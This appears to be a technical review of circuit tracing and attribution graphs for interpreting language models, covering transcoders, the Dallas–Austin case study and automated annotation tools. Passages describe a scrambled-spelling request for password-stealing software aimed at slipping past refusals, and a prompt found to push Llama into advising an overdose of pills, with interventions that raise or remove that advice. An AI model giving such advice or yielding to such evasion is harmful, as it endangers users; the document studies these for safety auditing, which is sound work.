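JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero and leaves larger values unchanged. Each feature then contributes to the MLP output at its own layer and at every later one:

$$\hat y^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Training brings $\hat y^\ell$ close to the real MLP output while keeping most features inactive. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model, had 30 million features, of which an average of 235 were active at each token.

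Features that write to many layers make the graph shorter. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a transcoder with separate features for each layer produced a seven-step path of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version reduced this path to features in the first layer. The shorter path is easier to read, but it may hide steps that the model takes.

Training the transcoder takes a lot of compute, but the same transcoder can be used for every prompt. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training takes about 210 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip, for a Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters, and about 3,800 hours for one with 9 billion.

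A replacement model is the original model with the transcoder in place of its MLP layers. In a small 18-layer research model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original about 50% of the time. The test was fairly demanding because it excluded tokens the original predicted with more than 80% confidence. Still, a replacement that disagrees with the original half the time can't be relied on to explain a particular answer.

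The researchers therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt. At every layer and token, they measure the difference between the transcoder's output and the real MLP output, and add this error back as a constant. They also fix the attention patterns and the normalisation factors, which rescale the residual stream, at their values from the original model. The local replacement model then reproduces the original output exactly. The added errors would produce this match even with a bad transcoder, so it isn't evidence that the features are right.

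Fixing these quantities makes the direct effect of one feature on another linear. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the source and $w_{s \to t}$ is the combined strength of all direct routes between the two features, through the residual stream and the attention heads. One backward pass from a target gives all its incoming edges, and their sum is exactly the target's input.

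Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feature that promotes the word "Austin" receives 1.2 from a Texas feature, 1.0 from a feature that promotes capital cities, and −0.3 from everything else. The total of 1.9 is above the Austin feature's threshold, which is 1.0, so the feature is active at 1.9. Without the Texas feature the input would be 0.7, and without the capital feature it would be 0.9, so losing either one would switch the Austin feature off. The two inputs form an AND gate, but the edges show only that they contribute 1.2 and 1.0. An edge measures how much a source adds to the input, which can be much less than the effect of removing that source.

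Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the last step is pruning. The algorithm takes the absolute values of the edges and rescales them so that the inputs to each node add up to 1. With $N$ for the resulting matrix, the influence of every node on every other is

$$N + N^2 + N^3 + \dots = (I - N)^{-1} - I$$

The first term counts direct paths, the second counts paths of two steps, and so on. By default, the algorithm keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges responsible for about 98% of the influence remaining in the pruned graph. This typically leaves 10% of the nodes and 0.2% of the edges. Ameisen and colleagues chose these thresholds by hand to make the graphs readable without losing the important paths.

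### Why one prompt is enough

EAP scores a connection by multiplying the difference between two activations by a slope. An edge in an attribution graph has the same form, $(a_s - 0) \, w_{s \to t}$, with zero in place of the second activation, so circuit tracing doesn't need an activation from a corrupted prompt. The slope is constant between zero and $a_s$ because everything that could change it is fixed, so circuit tracing doesn't need to average gradients along a path either.

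The graph therefore includes features that a well-chosen pair would cancel, as do the circuits that Marks and colleagues built from ordinary text. In graphs for addition, many features are active simply because the text is about numbers, and many others promote numbers in general. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, call such circuits "boring" and mostly leave them out of their diagrams. Ameisen and colleagues suggest comparing a family of related prompts and ignoring the features that are active on all of them. This would filter out shared features, as a contrastive pair does, but someone would have to choose the prompts.

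The graph also traces each likely next token separately, so to find out why "Austin" scored higher than "Houston", researchers have to specify both tokens and trace the difference between their logits.

### What people still have to do

A researcher first needs a prompt that makes the behaviour visible in a single token, because each graph explains the choice of one token. Small changes to the prompt can also matter. Ameisen and colleagues put "calc:" before their sums because the 18-layer model added much better with it.

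Next, the researcher works out what each feature stands for by reading texts on which it is active and looking at the tokens it promotes, and gives it a label. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from labels written by a language model, but generally found human labels more reliable. Human labels can also be wrong. The researchers took one feature for a detector of sums ending in 5, when it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. They could correct this mistake because they could test the feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. Nobody can list all harmful requests, so a similar mistake about a refusal feature would be harder to notice.

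Several features often play the same role, and the researcher groups them into a supernode. The prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG", activates three features for the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. The three belong together here because only the word's first letter matters. Another grouping might make more sense on a prompt about digital cameras. Ameisen and colleagues tried to form groups automatically by clustering features with similar outputs or connections, but no automatic method produced all the groupings they needed. They did not measure the quality of their own groups and left readers to judge it.

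Supernodes also compensate for features that are too narrow. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them, but each feature covered only some of the contexts. Larger transcoders had narrower features. Two graphs can therefore show the same mechanism with different features, and a person has to recognise that the mechanism is the same.

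Finally, the graph describes the replacement model, so researchers have to design tests of its predictions on the original model. They change a group of features and check whether other features and the output respond as predicted. They must choose the features, the strength of the change and the layers in which to apply it. Ameisen and colleagues call their choice of strength somewhat ad hoc. Setting features to zero often changed the output too little, so they usually used a negative multiple of the original value. For each group in the acronym study, they also chose the range of layers where the change suppressed the answer most.

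According to Lindsey and colleagues, an experienced reader can spot key mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually understands the overall picture within one to two hours, though the tests can take longer. The whole process is still far faster than the work on the indirect-object circuit, and the researcher doesn't need to know in advance what to look for.

That advantage is clearest in a study of rhyme. Claude 3.5 Haiku continued "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph contained features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the second line began. The researchers had expected the model to choose the rhyme only when it reached the end of the second line. Someone with that expectation would probably have built a contrastive pair to study the last few words, and might have missed these earlier features.

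The researchers needed one poem to make this finding. To test it, they suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and activated a "green" feature they had found in another poem. This changed the final word only when they did it at the line break. They found such planning features in only about half of the poems they examined.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A person would first recall that Dallas is in Texas, then recall the capital of Texas. The model might instead have learned a direct association between Dallas and Austin.

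Lindsey and colleagues computed the graph, labelled its features and grouped them into supernodes. The "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and the features for the word "capital" activate a group that promotes the names of capitals. The "Texas" features and this group both feed into features that promote "Austin", and both also raise the "Austin" logit directly. The graph thus contains the two steps, but also a shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin", and both routes contribute to the answer.

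The researchers fixed their labels and groups before running any tests. They then inhibited one group at a time in the original model:

- Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and the features that promote "Austin", but hardly affected those that promote capitals in general. The model named other state capitals.
- Inhibiting "capital" weakened the features that promote capitals and those that promote "Austin", but left "Texas" largely unchanged.
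- Inhibiting the features that promote capitals made the model continue with something other than a capital.

These results support two separate routes that meet at "Austin". They don't show that the "Texas" features determine which state the model uses, because inhibiting them could also damage the answer if they only kept the model on the subject of American states.

In a swap test, Lindsey and colleagues replaced "Dallas" in the prompt with "Oakland", computed a second graph and found a group of "California" features in the position that "Texas" had occupied. When they went back to the Dallas prompt, inhibited the "Texas" features and activated the "California" features, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence because general damage to the model would be unlikely to produce California's capital.

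Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) repeated the swap on Gemma-2 2B in *circuit-tracer*, using their open-source library of the same name. In layers 16 to 21, they multiplied the activations of the "Texas" features by −4 and set the "California" features to ten times their original value. The table gives the next-token probabilities after "Fact: The state containing Dallas has its capital in". Their paper lists only the five most likely tokens, so some values are upper limits.

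| Next token | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Austin | 0.441 | 0.087 |
| Sacramento | at most 0.036 | 0.303 |
| San | at most 0.036 | 0.112 |
| Texas | 0.041 | at most 0.041 |

Sacramento became the most likely answer only after a very strong intervention, and even then it had less than a third of the probability. "San" probably begins the name of a Californian city such as San Francisco, which suggests that the injected features promote California's cities in general as well as its capital.

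The Dallas and Oakland prompts are a contrastive pair, and the swap works much like activation patching, except that it moves only the features for one concept. The pair is well chosen because neither Austin nor Sacramento is the largest city in its state. The swap therefore doesn't change whether the capital is also the largest city, whereas replacing France with Canada did.

The swap can't show whether the "California" features represent only the state or also the answer "Sacramento", because "Sacramento" is both the predicted result and the answer to the Oakland prompt. A researcher could test this by taking the features from "The largest city in the state containing Oakland is" instead. The swap should still produce "Sacramento" if those features represent only the state, but "Los Angeles" if they represent the new prompt's answer. As with the carry in addition, someone has to work out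 what each possibility predicts.

With circuit tracing, researchers use contrastive prompt pairs to test hypotheses rather than to discover them. This saves effort because they can use the graph to decide which concept to vary, and they need a matching prompt only for hypotheses worth testing. The result still depends on which contrast they choose.

Some tests need no second prompt. Hanna and colleagues gave Gemma-2 2B the Spanish prompt "Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al" ("Fact: Michael Jordan plays"), which the model normally continued with "baloncesto en la NBA". When they set the Spanish features to −2 times their original values, it continued with "basket for the Boston Celtics". This shows that the features help keep the text in Spanish. Replacing them with French features would test whether they specify the language, but that would again require a prompt in French.

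### How closely the graphs match the model

Ameisen and colleagues also tested the graphs without choosing a hypothesis for each prompt. On 20 prompts, they ablated every feature in each prompt's graph and measured the effect on later features. The rank correlation between the graphs' predictions and the measured effects averaged 0.72, so the graphs are a good but inexact guide to which features influence which others.

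Another experiment applied the same change to the local replacement model and the original model. One layer later, the resulting changes pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. Their sizes matched less well, and the differences grew considerably over the following layers. A graph may therefore be more reliable about a single step than about a chain through most of the model.

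The successful tests in the case studies don't contradict this, because they are less demanding. They change several features at once, check mainly whether other groups of features become stronger or weaker, and use settings that produce a clear effect. Part of the agreement between prediction and result is also automatic, because with attention fixed, the predicted effect of one feature on the next follows almost directly from the weights used to draw the edge. The informative results are the later effects in the chain and the change in the model's answer. Lindsey and colleagues give the most weight to the change in the answer.

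The researchers who developed the method also estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is a rough personal judgement of their own method, not a measured success rate. The published examples are all successes, and even in these the diagrams show only a small part of the mechanism.

The estimate affects the reading time, $r$ in the formula $B(d + nc + r)$. If a graph takes one to two hours to read and only one in four is useful, each useful graph takes four to eight hours, assuming that the failures take as long to read as the successes. A researcher may abandon a hopeless graph much sooner. But one graph covers only one prompt, and a behaviour may need many graphs. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that if a safety audit using this method finds no problem in a model, this is only weak evidence that there is none.

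### What the graphs leave out

Attribution graphs show what information an attention head moved, but not why the head attended where it did. When Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", the graph has an edge from the earlier "Sally" to the output. It omits the interesting part, which is that the head attended to this word because it followed an earlier "Aunt". Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that older methods could explain this behaviour, so circuit tracing is arguably a step backwards for such prompts.

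The gap is more serious for multiple-choice questions. When the model answers "B" to a question about the year World War II ended, the graph traces the answer to the letter "B" in the list of options but doesn't show how the model knew that 1945 was correct.

Reconstruction errors hide other mechanisms. They appear in the graph as error nodes, which influence later features but have no inputs of their own, so researchers can't trace the computation back past them. In one test, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request, written with scrambled spelling and capitals, for password-stealing software. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had activated the refusal features. This is a poor result for a method that might help with safety, because people trying to get around a model's safeguards often use unusual text.

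The third gap is that the graph includes only active features, but a model may answer a question because something has switched a feature off. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for being unable to answer are active by default, and features for familiar people suppress them. Explaining why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan requires finding these suppressed features among tens of millions of inactive ones.

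Ameisen and colleagues found the features involved in suppression by comparing prompts about known people, such as Michael Jordan, with prompts about unknown ones, such as the invented "Michael Batkin". They looked for features that were active on at least one prompt in each pair. So for mechanisms that work by suppression, they needed a designed contrast to find the features before they could test them. They expect contrastive pairs to be key to many future circuit analyses. As an alternative that needs no pair, they suggest ablating active features one at a time to see which inactive ones switch on.

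### Replication on open models

Researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind later published a joint report on reproducing and extending the method. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues write that several independent implementations gave generally sensible graphs, though some parts were missing or impossible to interpret. In Gemma-2 2B, the Dallas prompt again produced both the route through Texas and the shortcut.

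Another experiment used Llama-3.2 1B and the fragment "Because the suspect changed the file". The sentence could continue with "he was arrested", which makes the file the thing changed, or with "was discarded", which makes it the subject of a new clause. The graphs contained features that track clause boundaries, and changing these features changed the continuation. Both readings begin with the same words, so the fragment itself supplies the contrast, but a linguist had to know that such sentences would be informative.

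Goodfire applied the method to GPT-2 completing "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", a task that earlier researchers had studied with patching. The model should continue with a number above 11. The graph contained features that suppress smaller numbers when the first year ends in a number close to 11, and others that promote large numbers whatever the first year is. It also contained a feature that promotes even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help with the task. This account differs somewhat from the earlier one. The narrow features may be partly a product of the transcoder, because it is trained to use few features at a time.

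Attribution graphs may also obscure how models do arithmetic. Other researchers have found evidence that models represent numbers along a helix and add them using something like trigonometry, whereas attribution graphs of addition show a table of special cases. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues warn that transcoders can break up this kind of geometric structure even when they reproduce the model's outputs.

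An attribution graph is like the trace of a single run of a program. It can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but it doesn't directly show how the model adds numbers in general. Finding the general method requires comparing graphs for many prompts.

The library makes producing those graphs much easier. It handles models of up to 14 billion parameters, and people can use it without writing code on the website Neuronpedia, where users had generated more than 7,000 graphs by the time of the joint report. However, understanding a graph still takes much more effort than making one. Hanna and colleagues describe labelling features and forming supernodes as highly manual, and say that nobody yet knows how to combine several graphs into one account of a task.

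### Adding attention to the graphs

Anthropic researchers first tried to replace attention layers with readable features too. They described multitoken transcoders in the company's online paper series, the Transformer Circuits Thread. These transcoders combine the attention patterns of several heads into a separate pattern for each feature. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) report in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* that this approach accumulated too much error from layer to layer. They chose to explain the model's existing heads instead.

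A head's attention score depends on the residual stream at two positions, the one that looks (the query) and the one it looks at (the key). If features $i$ are active at the first with activations $a_i$ and directions $v_i$, and features $j$ at the second, the score is

$$\text{score} = \sum_i \sum_j a_i\, a_j\; v_i^\top W_{QK}\, v_j + \text{terms for bias and error}$$

where $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key weights. Each term shows how much one pair of features contributes to the attention score. Listing the largest terms explains the score, again without a corrupted prompt. The method also records which heads carry each edge of the graph.

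On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the important heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. An earlier step marks "Sally" as such a name because it follows "Aunt". Kamath and colleagues tested this by weakening the features for aunts' and uncles' names in about 3% to 10% of the model's heads. The model then stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts. They needed to weaken the features in so many heads probably because other heads took over, like the backup heads in the indirect-object circuit. When they fixed the attention of the remaining heads, weakening the features in fewer than half as many heads was enough.

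For the question about World War II, the heads respond to features that mark an answer as correct. The researchers suppressed these features at option B and activated them at A or C, which changed the model's choice to match. The researchers didn't need a second question because the three options provide the contrast within one prompt. In a French prompt asking for the opposite of "petit" ("small"), suppressing the features for "opposite" made the model give words similar in meaning to "petit".

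The researchers designed these tests by hand. They selected the features and heads after inspecting the graph, then varied the strength of the intervention. To separate the contributions of individual heads, Kamath and colleagues use sparse autoencoders on the residual stream instead of transcoders. Attribution through the MLP layers is then no longer linear, as it was in the earlier graphs, so the edges may hold only for inputs very close to the prompt.

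Positions also compete for attention, so a head may attend to one word partly because something lowers the score of another. The formula includes these negative terms, but Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to pick out the important ones and must look for them manually.

Other work on attention, *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026), uses a contrastive method from the start to split the space where queries and keys interact into a few readable components. A head's score is high when matching features of the query and key line up within one of these components.

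In 2026, Anthropic researchers also presented HeadVis in the Transformer Circuits Thread and used it to study attention heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The tool displays a head's attention patterns, its outputs and the features that affect it, so that a person can propose what the head does and check the idea on more text. This check matters because a head can behave quite differently on a broad range of text than on the dataset where researchers first studied it. A head that attends to aunts' names in one graph may therefore have a more general function, and a person has to examine it on many other prompts to find out.

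## Automating the grouping and testing of attribution graphs

Analyzing an attribution graph by hand involves describing its features, grouping them into supernodes, and testing the resulting explanation by intervention. Several systems published since late 2025 automate parts of this work.

Success at one job doesn't guarantee success at the others. For example, a feature in the graph for "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" might respond to mentions of Texas. That description can be accurate, and a group of five such features can be coherent, even if none of them influences the answer "Austin", which we can only find out by intervening on them.

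### Grouping features from their descriptions

*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) uses a language model, GPT-5 mini, to describe and group the features. For each feature, GPT-5 mini is given five texts on which the feature is highly active, along with the tokens the feature most promotes and suppresses, and writes a short description. It then uses the descriptions to group the 50 most influential features into supernodes, assigns the remaining features in batches of 50, merges equivalent groups and drops irrelevant ones. Annotating a graph with 40 to 80 features costs about 5 cents, and one with about 585 features about 60 cents.

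The researchers compared the results with 15 hand-annotated graphs of Gemma-2-2B. In one test, a language model reads a supernode's description and picks which one of ten described features belongs to it. In the other, the model picks the five of ten texts that activate features in the supernode.

| Supernodes made by | Features per group | Finds the right feature | Finds the right texts |
|---|---|---|---|
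| People | 4.9 | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| GPT-5 mini, 50 most influential features | 4.0 | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| GPT-5 mini, all features | 26.4 | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random grouping | not reported | 22.1% | 54.7% |

By these measures, the automatic groups are at least as interpretable as the human ones. But their large advantage in finding features may come from the wrong options, which are features left out of every group. People grouped about 34 features per graph and ignored most of the rest, some of which probably fitted one of their groups. When GPT-5 mini sorts every feature, it leaves out only those it judges irrelevant, which are easier to rule out. This would explain why its score stays close to 82% when it sorts up to 200 features and rises to 93% only when it sorts all of them.

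Neither test involves an intervention. A group of Texas features labelled "Texas" would score well whether or not the model used it.

Patel and colleagues came closer to a causal test with 100 questions about capitals, half with a US state as the intermediate step and half with a country. GPT-5 mini produced a supernode for the right state or country on 97 of them. It left the relevant features ungrouped on two others, and the pruned graph for the last question contained no relevant features. Switching these supernodes off made the correct answer less likely, and doubling their activations made it more likely, even on questions the model had got wrong.

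These interventions show that the groups matter, but they are weaker evidence of how well the method would work on an unfamiliar mechanism. GPT-5 mini is given the question and the model's likely answers, and its training data presumably included the fact that Dallas is in Texas. It is instructed to take names from the feature descriptions instead of the question, but also to preserve intermediate reasoning steps. On such a familiar task, it is hard to tell how much of its output comes from the feature descriptions and how much it could have produced without them. The results on arithmetic were less encouraging because the labels were too coarse to capture the structure that earlier research had found.

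### Grouping features by their responses to new prompts

The texts on which a feature is most active may not show what the feature does on the prompt being studied. In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2025) therefore observe each feature on new prompts about the same concepts. A language model extracts the concepts from the original prompt and writes four or five probes, such as "The capital city of Texas is Austin". A program then records where each feature is most active.

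One feature in the Dallas graph peaks on the word "is". Across the probes it also peaks on "the" and "as", and it activates most strongly on the "the" just before "capital city". The program therefore classifies it as a feature that promotes the word "capital", rather than as a detector of "is". If a feature peaks on the same content word in at least 80% of the probes, the program classifies it as a detector of that word. Other fixed rules identify features that respond to a family of related words or to a relationship. The program groups features with the same role and name into a supernode.

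Because the rules are explicit, a researcher can check why any feature was put in its group. Birardi and Paulo tuned the rules' thresholds by hand on a few pilot graphs and did not measure how much the results depend on these thresholds. The word lists are also specific to English, and the rules produced incoherent results on a French prompt until they added French words.

For the Dallas prompt, the method placed 458 features in eight supernodes. The replacement score was 0.53, meaning that 53% of the influence from the prompt to the output passes through grouped features. The completeness score was 0.83, which is the share of the nodes' inputs that come from grouped features, weighted by influence on the output. A human annotation of the same prompt scored 0.30 and 0.70, but it contained only 21 features. Both scores measure how much of the graph the groups cover. Shuffling the 458 features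 among the eight supernodes wouldn't change the scores, so they can't show that the grouping is right.

The 2026 version adds a much better test, with 44,596 interventions in Gemma-2-2B. Each one suppresses the supernodes for one entity and amplifies those for another, as in the earlier swap from Texas to California. An intervention succeeds if the model's continuation contains the first token of the new answer. The prompts come from four domains, and each involves three concepts. In the capitals domain, these are the city in the question, the state as the intermediate step, and the capital as the answer.

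| Domain | Pairs | Intermediate step only | All three concepts | Best setting for each pair | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US state capitals | 2,450 | 24.1% | 31.5% | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Authors of books | 90 | 63.3% | 5.6% | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Company founders | 132 | 9.1% | 23.5% | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| Painters' first names | 90 | 1.1% | 3.3% | 18.9% | 1.1% |

The random features match the labelled ones in number and distribution over the layers, but they almost never redirect the answer. This shows that the labels carry information about what the features do. Choosing features by their influence in the graph, without regard to their labels, succeeded for only 4.2% of the state pairs.

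However, Birardi and Paulo reached 72.8% by searching. For each pair, they tried all seven combinations of the three concepts and, if all failed, looked for a better strength. The best single combination, state and capital together, succeeded for 43.6% of pairs. The random control had three attempts per pair instead of seven, which is far too small a difference to explain the gap between the control's success rate and theirs. But searching until the predicted answer appears tests an explanation less strictly than using a setting fixed in advance.

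The concept the experimenter changes also matters. Amplifying features that promote "Sacramento" should produce "Sacramento" even if the model never reasons through California. Changing only the intermediate step avoids most of this problem, and the evidence from such tests is strong for books, moderate for states and almost absent for painters.

The comparison with human labels covers only swaps towards Dallas, the one prompt with a human annotation. Swaps from the other 49 states succeeded in 40 cases with the automatic groups and 38 with the human groups. The automatic method chose the features to suppress in both conditions, so only half of each intervention differed. Still, 21 hand-picked features did almost as well as the much larger automatic groups.

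Some failures show why a plausible label needs testing. In a swap from Windows to Oculus, Birardi and Paulo amplified features labelled as the company, expecting the model to name the founder, Palmer Luckey. Instead, "Rift", Oculus's product, reached a probability of about 55%. They suggest that the company groups in this domain actually represent products.

### Grouping neurons by what they read and write

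Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, automate the description, the grouping and the interventions. Their graphs consist of the model's own MLP neurons, the individual units of its MLP layers, so they don't need a transcoder. They also don't rely on the texts where a neuron is most active. For each prompt, they calculate which tokens drive the neuron and which outputs it promotes. With $z_u$ for the activation of neuron $u$, $x_i$ for the vector of input token $i$, and $\ell_j$ for the logit of possible next token $j$, the two parts of this *attribution profile* are

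$$\text{input}_i(u) = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial z_u}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \text{output}_j(u) = z_u\, \frac{\partial \ell_j}{\partial z_u}$$

Two neurons belong together if both parts of their profiles are similar. With $a$ for the cosine similarity of the input parts and $b$ for that of the output parts, and any negative value replaced by zero, their similarity on one prompt is the harmonic mean

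$$s = \frac{2ab}{a + b}$$

If $a$ is 0.9 and $b$ is 0.1, an ordinary average would be 0.5, but $s$ is only 0.18. Two neurons that both respond to "Dallas" but push the outputs in opposite directions have a similarity of zero. This is useful because the effects of suppressing both neurons would partly cancel out. When the researchers sorted the neurons for a set of questions about capitals into 16 groups, only 0.1% of the pairs within groups had entirely opposite effects, compared with 14.4% when they applied k-means directly to the profiles.

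The program averages $s$ over all prompts in which both neurons appear, then uses spectral clustering to sort the neurons into a number of groups that the researchers choose. A language model writes separate descriptions of what each group reads and what it promotes, and a second model uses each description to predict the group's scores. The correlation between the predicted and actual scores measures the quality of the description.

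On eight groups that people had made for the Dallas question, an expert's descriptions of the inputs had an average correlation of 0.779, and the language model's had 0.774. For the outputs, the language model's descriptions scored higher (0.812 against 0.648). The comparison favours the language model, because it had 20 attempts at each description and the program kept the one that scored highest on this same measure.

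Arora and colleagues then ran the whole process on the capital questions in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and tested the groups by setting their neurons to zero. For the Dallas question, the model normally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Without the group labelled "capital city first token", it gave "Texas" 93.4%, as one would expect if it had found the state but could no longer name the capital. Without the group labelled "Dallas Texas", "Austin" fell to 52.7% and "Oklahoma" rose to 22.1%. This supports the label, but because the group combines the city with the state, ablating it can't show whether the model infers the state from the city.

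### Labels that predict the wrong effect

A less familiar case is a prompt that can get Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to give dangerous medical advice. The user complains about earlier "ridiculous" advice, has five pills left over and is in a hurry, and the model may recommend taking all five at once. Chowdhury and colleagues found this prompt automatically in 2025 and tested 150 variants, whose rates of eliciting harmful advice ranged from 0% to 88.5%.

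Arora and colleagues sorted the neurons active on these variants into 20 groups. They switched groups off or doubled their activations on the original prompt and generated 50 replies for each setting. A language model judged whether each reply gave harmful advice, and 28% did when no group was changed. The correlations in the table are between how strongly a group contributes on each variant and how often that variant elicits harmful advice.

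| Automatic label | Correlation with harm | Harmful when switched off | Harmful when doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| pills safety redirect | −0.70 | 88% | 20% |
| ridiculous-to-introductory | +0.71 | 12% | 90% |
| urgent medication reminders | −0.41 | 0% | 52% |
| medication safety deflection | −0.57 | 0% | 38% |
| unsafe pill advice framing | +0.24 | 56% | 38% |

The first two groups behave as their correlations suggest, which is a substantial result. The researchers didn't need to propose in advance that the word "ridiculous" made the prompt effective, and the experiment measured whole replies instead of a single token.

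The last two labels agree with the correlations, but the interventions show that they are misleading. If a group deflects unsafe requests, switching it off should make harmful advice more common, but here it eliminated harmful advice. Switching off the group for "unsafe pill advice framing" should have lowered the rate of harmful advice, but it doubled the rate.

The group labelled "urgent medication reminders" also has a negative correlation, yet harmful advice disappeared without it. Arora and colleagues think it handles general instruction-following on this prompt. An auditor who relied only on the labels and correlations would have misunderstood several of these groups. The automatic intervention revealed the problem, but someone still has to compare the result with the label and find a better explanation.

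### Predicting a patch instead of running it

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) had a model predict the outcome of an experiment on itself. Their training data came from CounterFact, a collection of factual statements (Meng and colleagues, 2022). A typical pair of prompts is "Paris is the capital of" and "Rome is the capital of". They patched activations from one prompt into the other and recorded whether the model's answer changed, and to what. They then fine-tuned a copy of the model to predict this result from the first prompt, the patched position and layers, and the replacement activation.

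Without this training, Qwen3-8B exactly predicted the outcomes of experiments on itself in 5.0% of cases. With it, the figure rose to 64.0%. Llama-3.1-8B, trained to predict the same experiments on Qwen, reached 54.1%. Li and colleagues conclude that a model has some advantage in explaining itself.

This method still needs a pair, because the replacement activation comes from the second prompt and the training answers come from thousands of real patching experiments. It probably doesn't save computation on a single patch, since patching takes only one more run of the original model and gives the exact result. It would be more useful if the trained model could answer questions about behaviours nobody has written pairs for, but both prompts in each CounterFact pair state the same kind of fact. Li and colleagues write that such explanations must always be checked with more rigorous techniques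 in high-stakes cases.

### Where the prompts come from

These systems automate different jobs, and they differ in what people have to supply.

| System | Describing | Grouping | Testing | Source of the prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 mini | A program changes the group for a known intermediate step | Capital questions from a template; Wikipedia |
| Birardi and Paulo | Fixed rules | Fixed rules | A program swaps known entities | Researchers choose the domains; a language model writes the probes |
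| Arora and colleagues | Language models | Clustering, with the number of groups chosen by hand | A program switches groups off or doubles them | Existing capital questions and jailbreak variants |
| Li and colleagues | A trained model | Not part of the method | A trained model predicts the result | CounterFact pairs |

In probe prompting, the probes are all variations on the original theme. Birardi and Paulo expect near-miss probes, which differ from the original in a concept the model might confuse with the right one, to distinguish features better, but they leave these to future work. Such probes would resemble contrastive pairs, so a language model that writes them could make the same mistakes as any other generator of pairs.

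Three of the four systems were tested mainly or entirely on factual recall, where a table supplies both the contrasting entity and the right answer. The medical prompt goes beyond factual recall, but Chowdhury and colleagues had already found the behaviour and collected variants with different outcomes. *Circuit Oracle* (Tan, Kabir and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more general tool, a team of AI agents that analyses attribution graphs in response to questions in ordinary language, though a person still has to know what to ask.

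Patel and colleagues' search of Wikipedia is the only experiment here that doesn't start from a known behaviour. They took 1,000 passages in which Gemma-2-2B predicted the next word correctly but with a probability of at most 80%. GPT-5 mini annotated the graphs, and GPT-5.4 then scored each one for signs of interesting computation, such as a hidden intermediate step or several competing answers. The researchers read ten of the graphs and considered two interesting.

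In one example, the model continues "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". The graph contains many features for rivers and streams, although the passage doesn't mention water. When allowed to continue, the model wrote "Fork of the Flathead River", so it may have planned the phrase. In the other example, the graph for a sentence about a film that won "the Academy Award for Best" has separate supernodes for several award categories, which suggests that the model considers them in parallel.

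### Cheap hypotheses and expensive tests

Patel and colleagues present their labels only as hypotheses. Wrong labels are a much smaller problem if people treat them this way and test them before believing them. Annotating 1,000 graphs at 5 cents each costs about $50, while reading them by hand at one to two hours each would take 1,000 to 2,000 hours. Even if each of the ten selected graphs took that long to read, people would need only five to ten hours to find each interesting one, in text that nobody had chosen because it looked promising. They could use the time they save to run interventions.

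I find no good answer to this argument as far as reading is concerned.

 The remaining cost is testing. If $t$ is the cost of testing one explanation, the formula becomes

$$\text{total cost} = B\,(d + nc + r + t)$$

Automatic annotation reduces $r$, the effort of reading and naming a circuit. It reduces $t$ only when a program already has the contrast and the predicted answer, as with state capitals.

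Testing also can't recover hypotheses missed during annotation. Nobody on the project read the other 990 Wikipedia graphs closely, so the number of interesting ones is unknown. The scoring instructions used published discoveries, including the hidden "Texas" step, as examples, and this may favour familiar kinds of mechanism. Reading a random sample of the rejected graphs would give a rough estimate of what the search missed.

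Testing a new hypothesis requires a prompt that can distinguish it from the alternatives, as the river example shows. The river features could reflect a planned phrase, or only the fact that roads often follow rivers. Suppressing them might make "Fork" less likely in either case, so a better test would add a second sentence that the model also completes with "Fork" but that doesn't mention a road. The river features should be active there too if the model plans the phrase, but not if they depend on the road.
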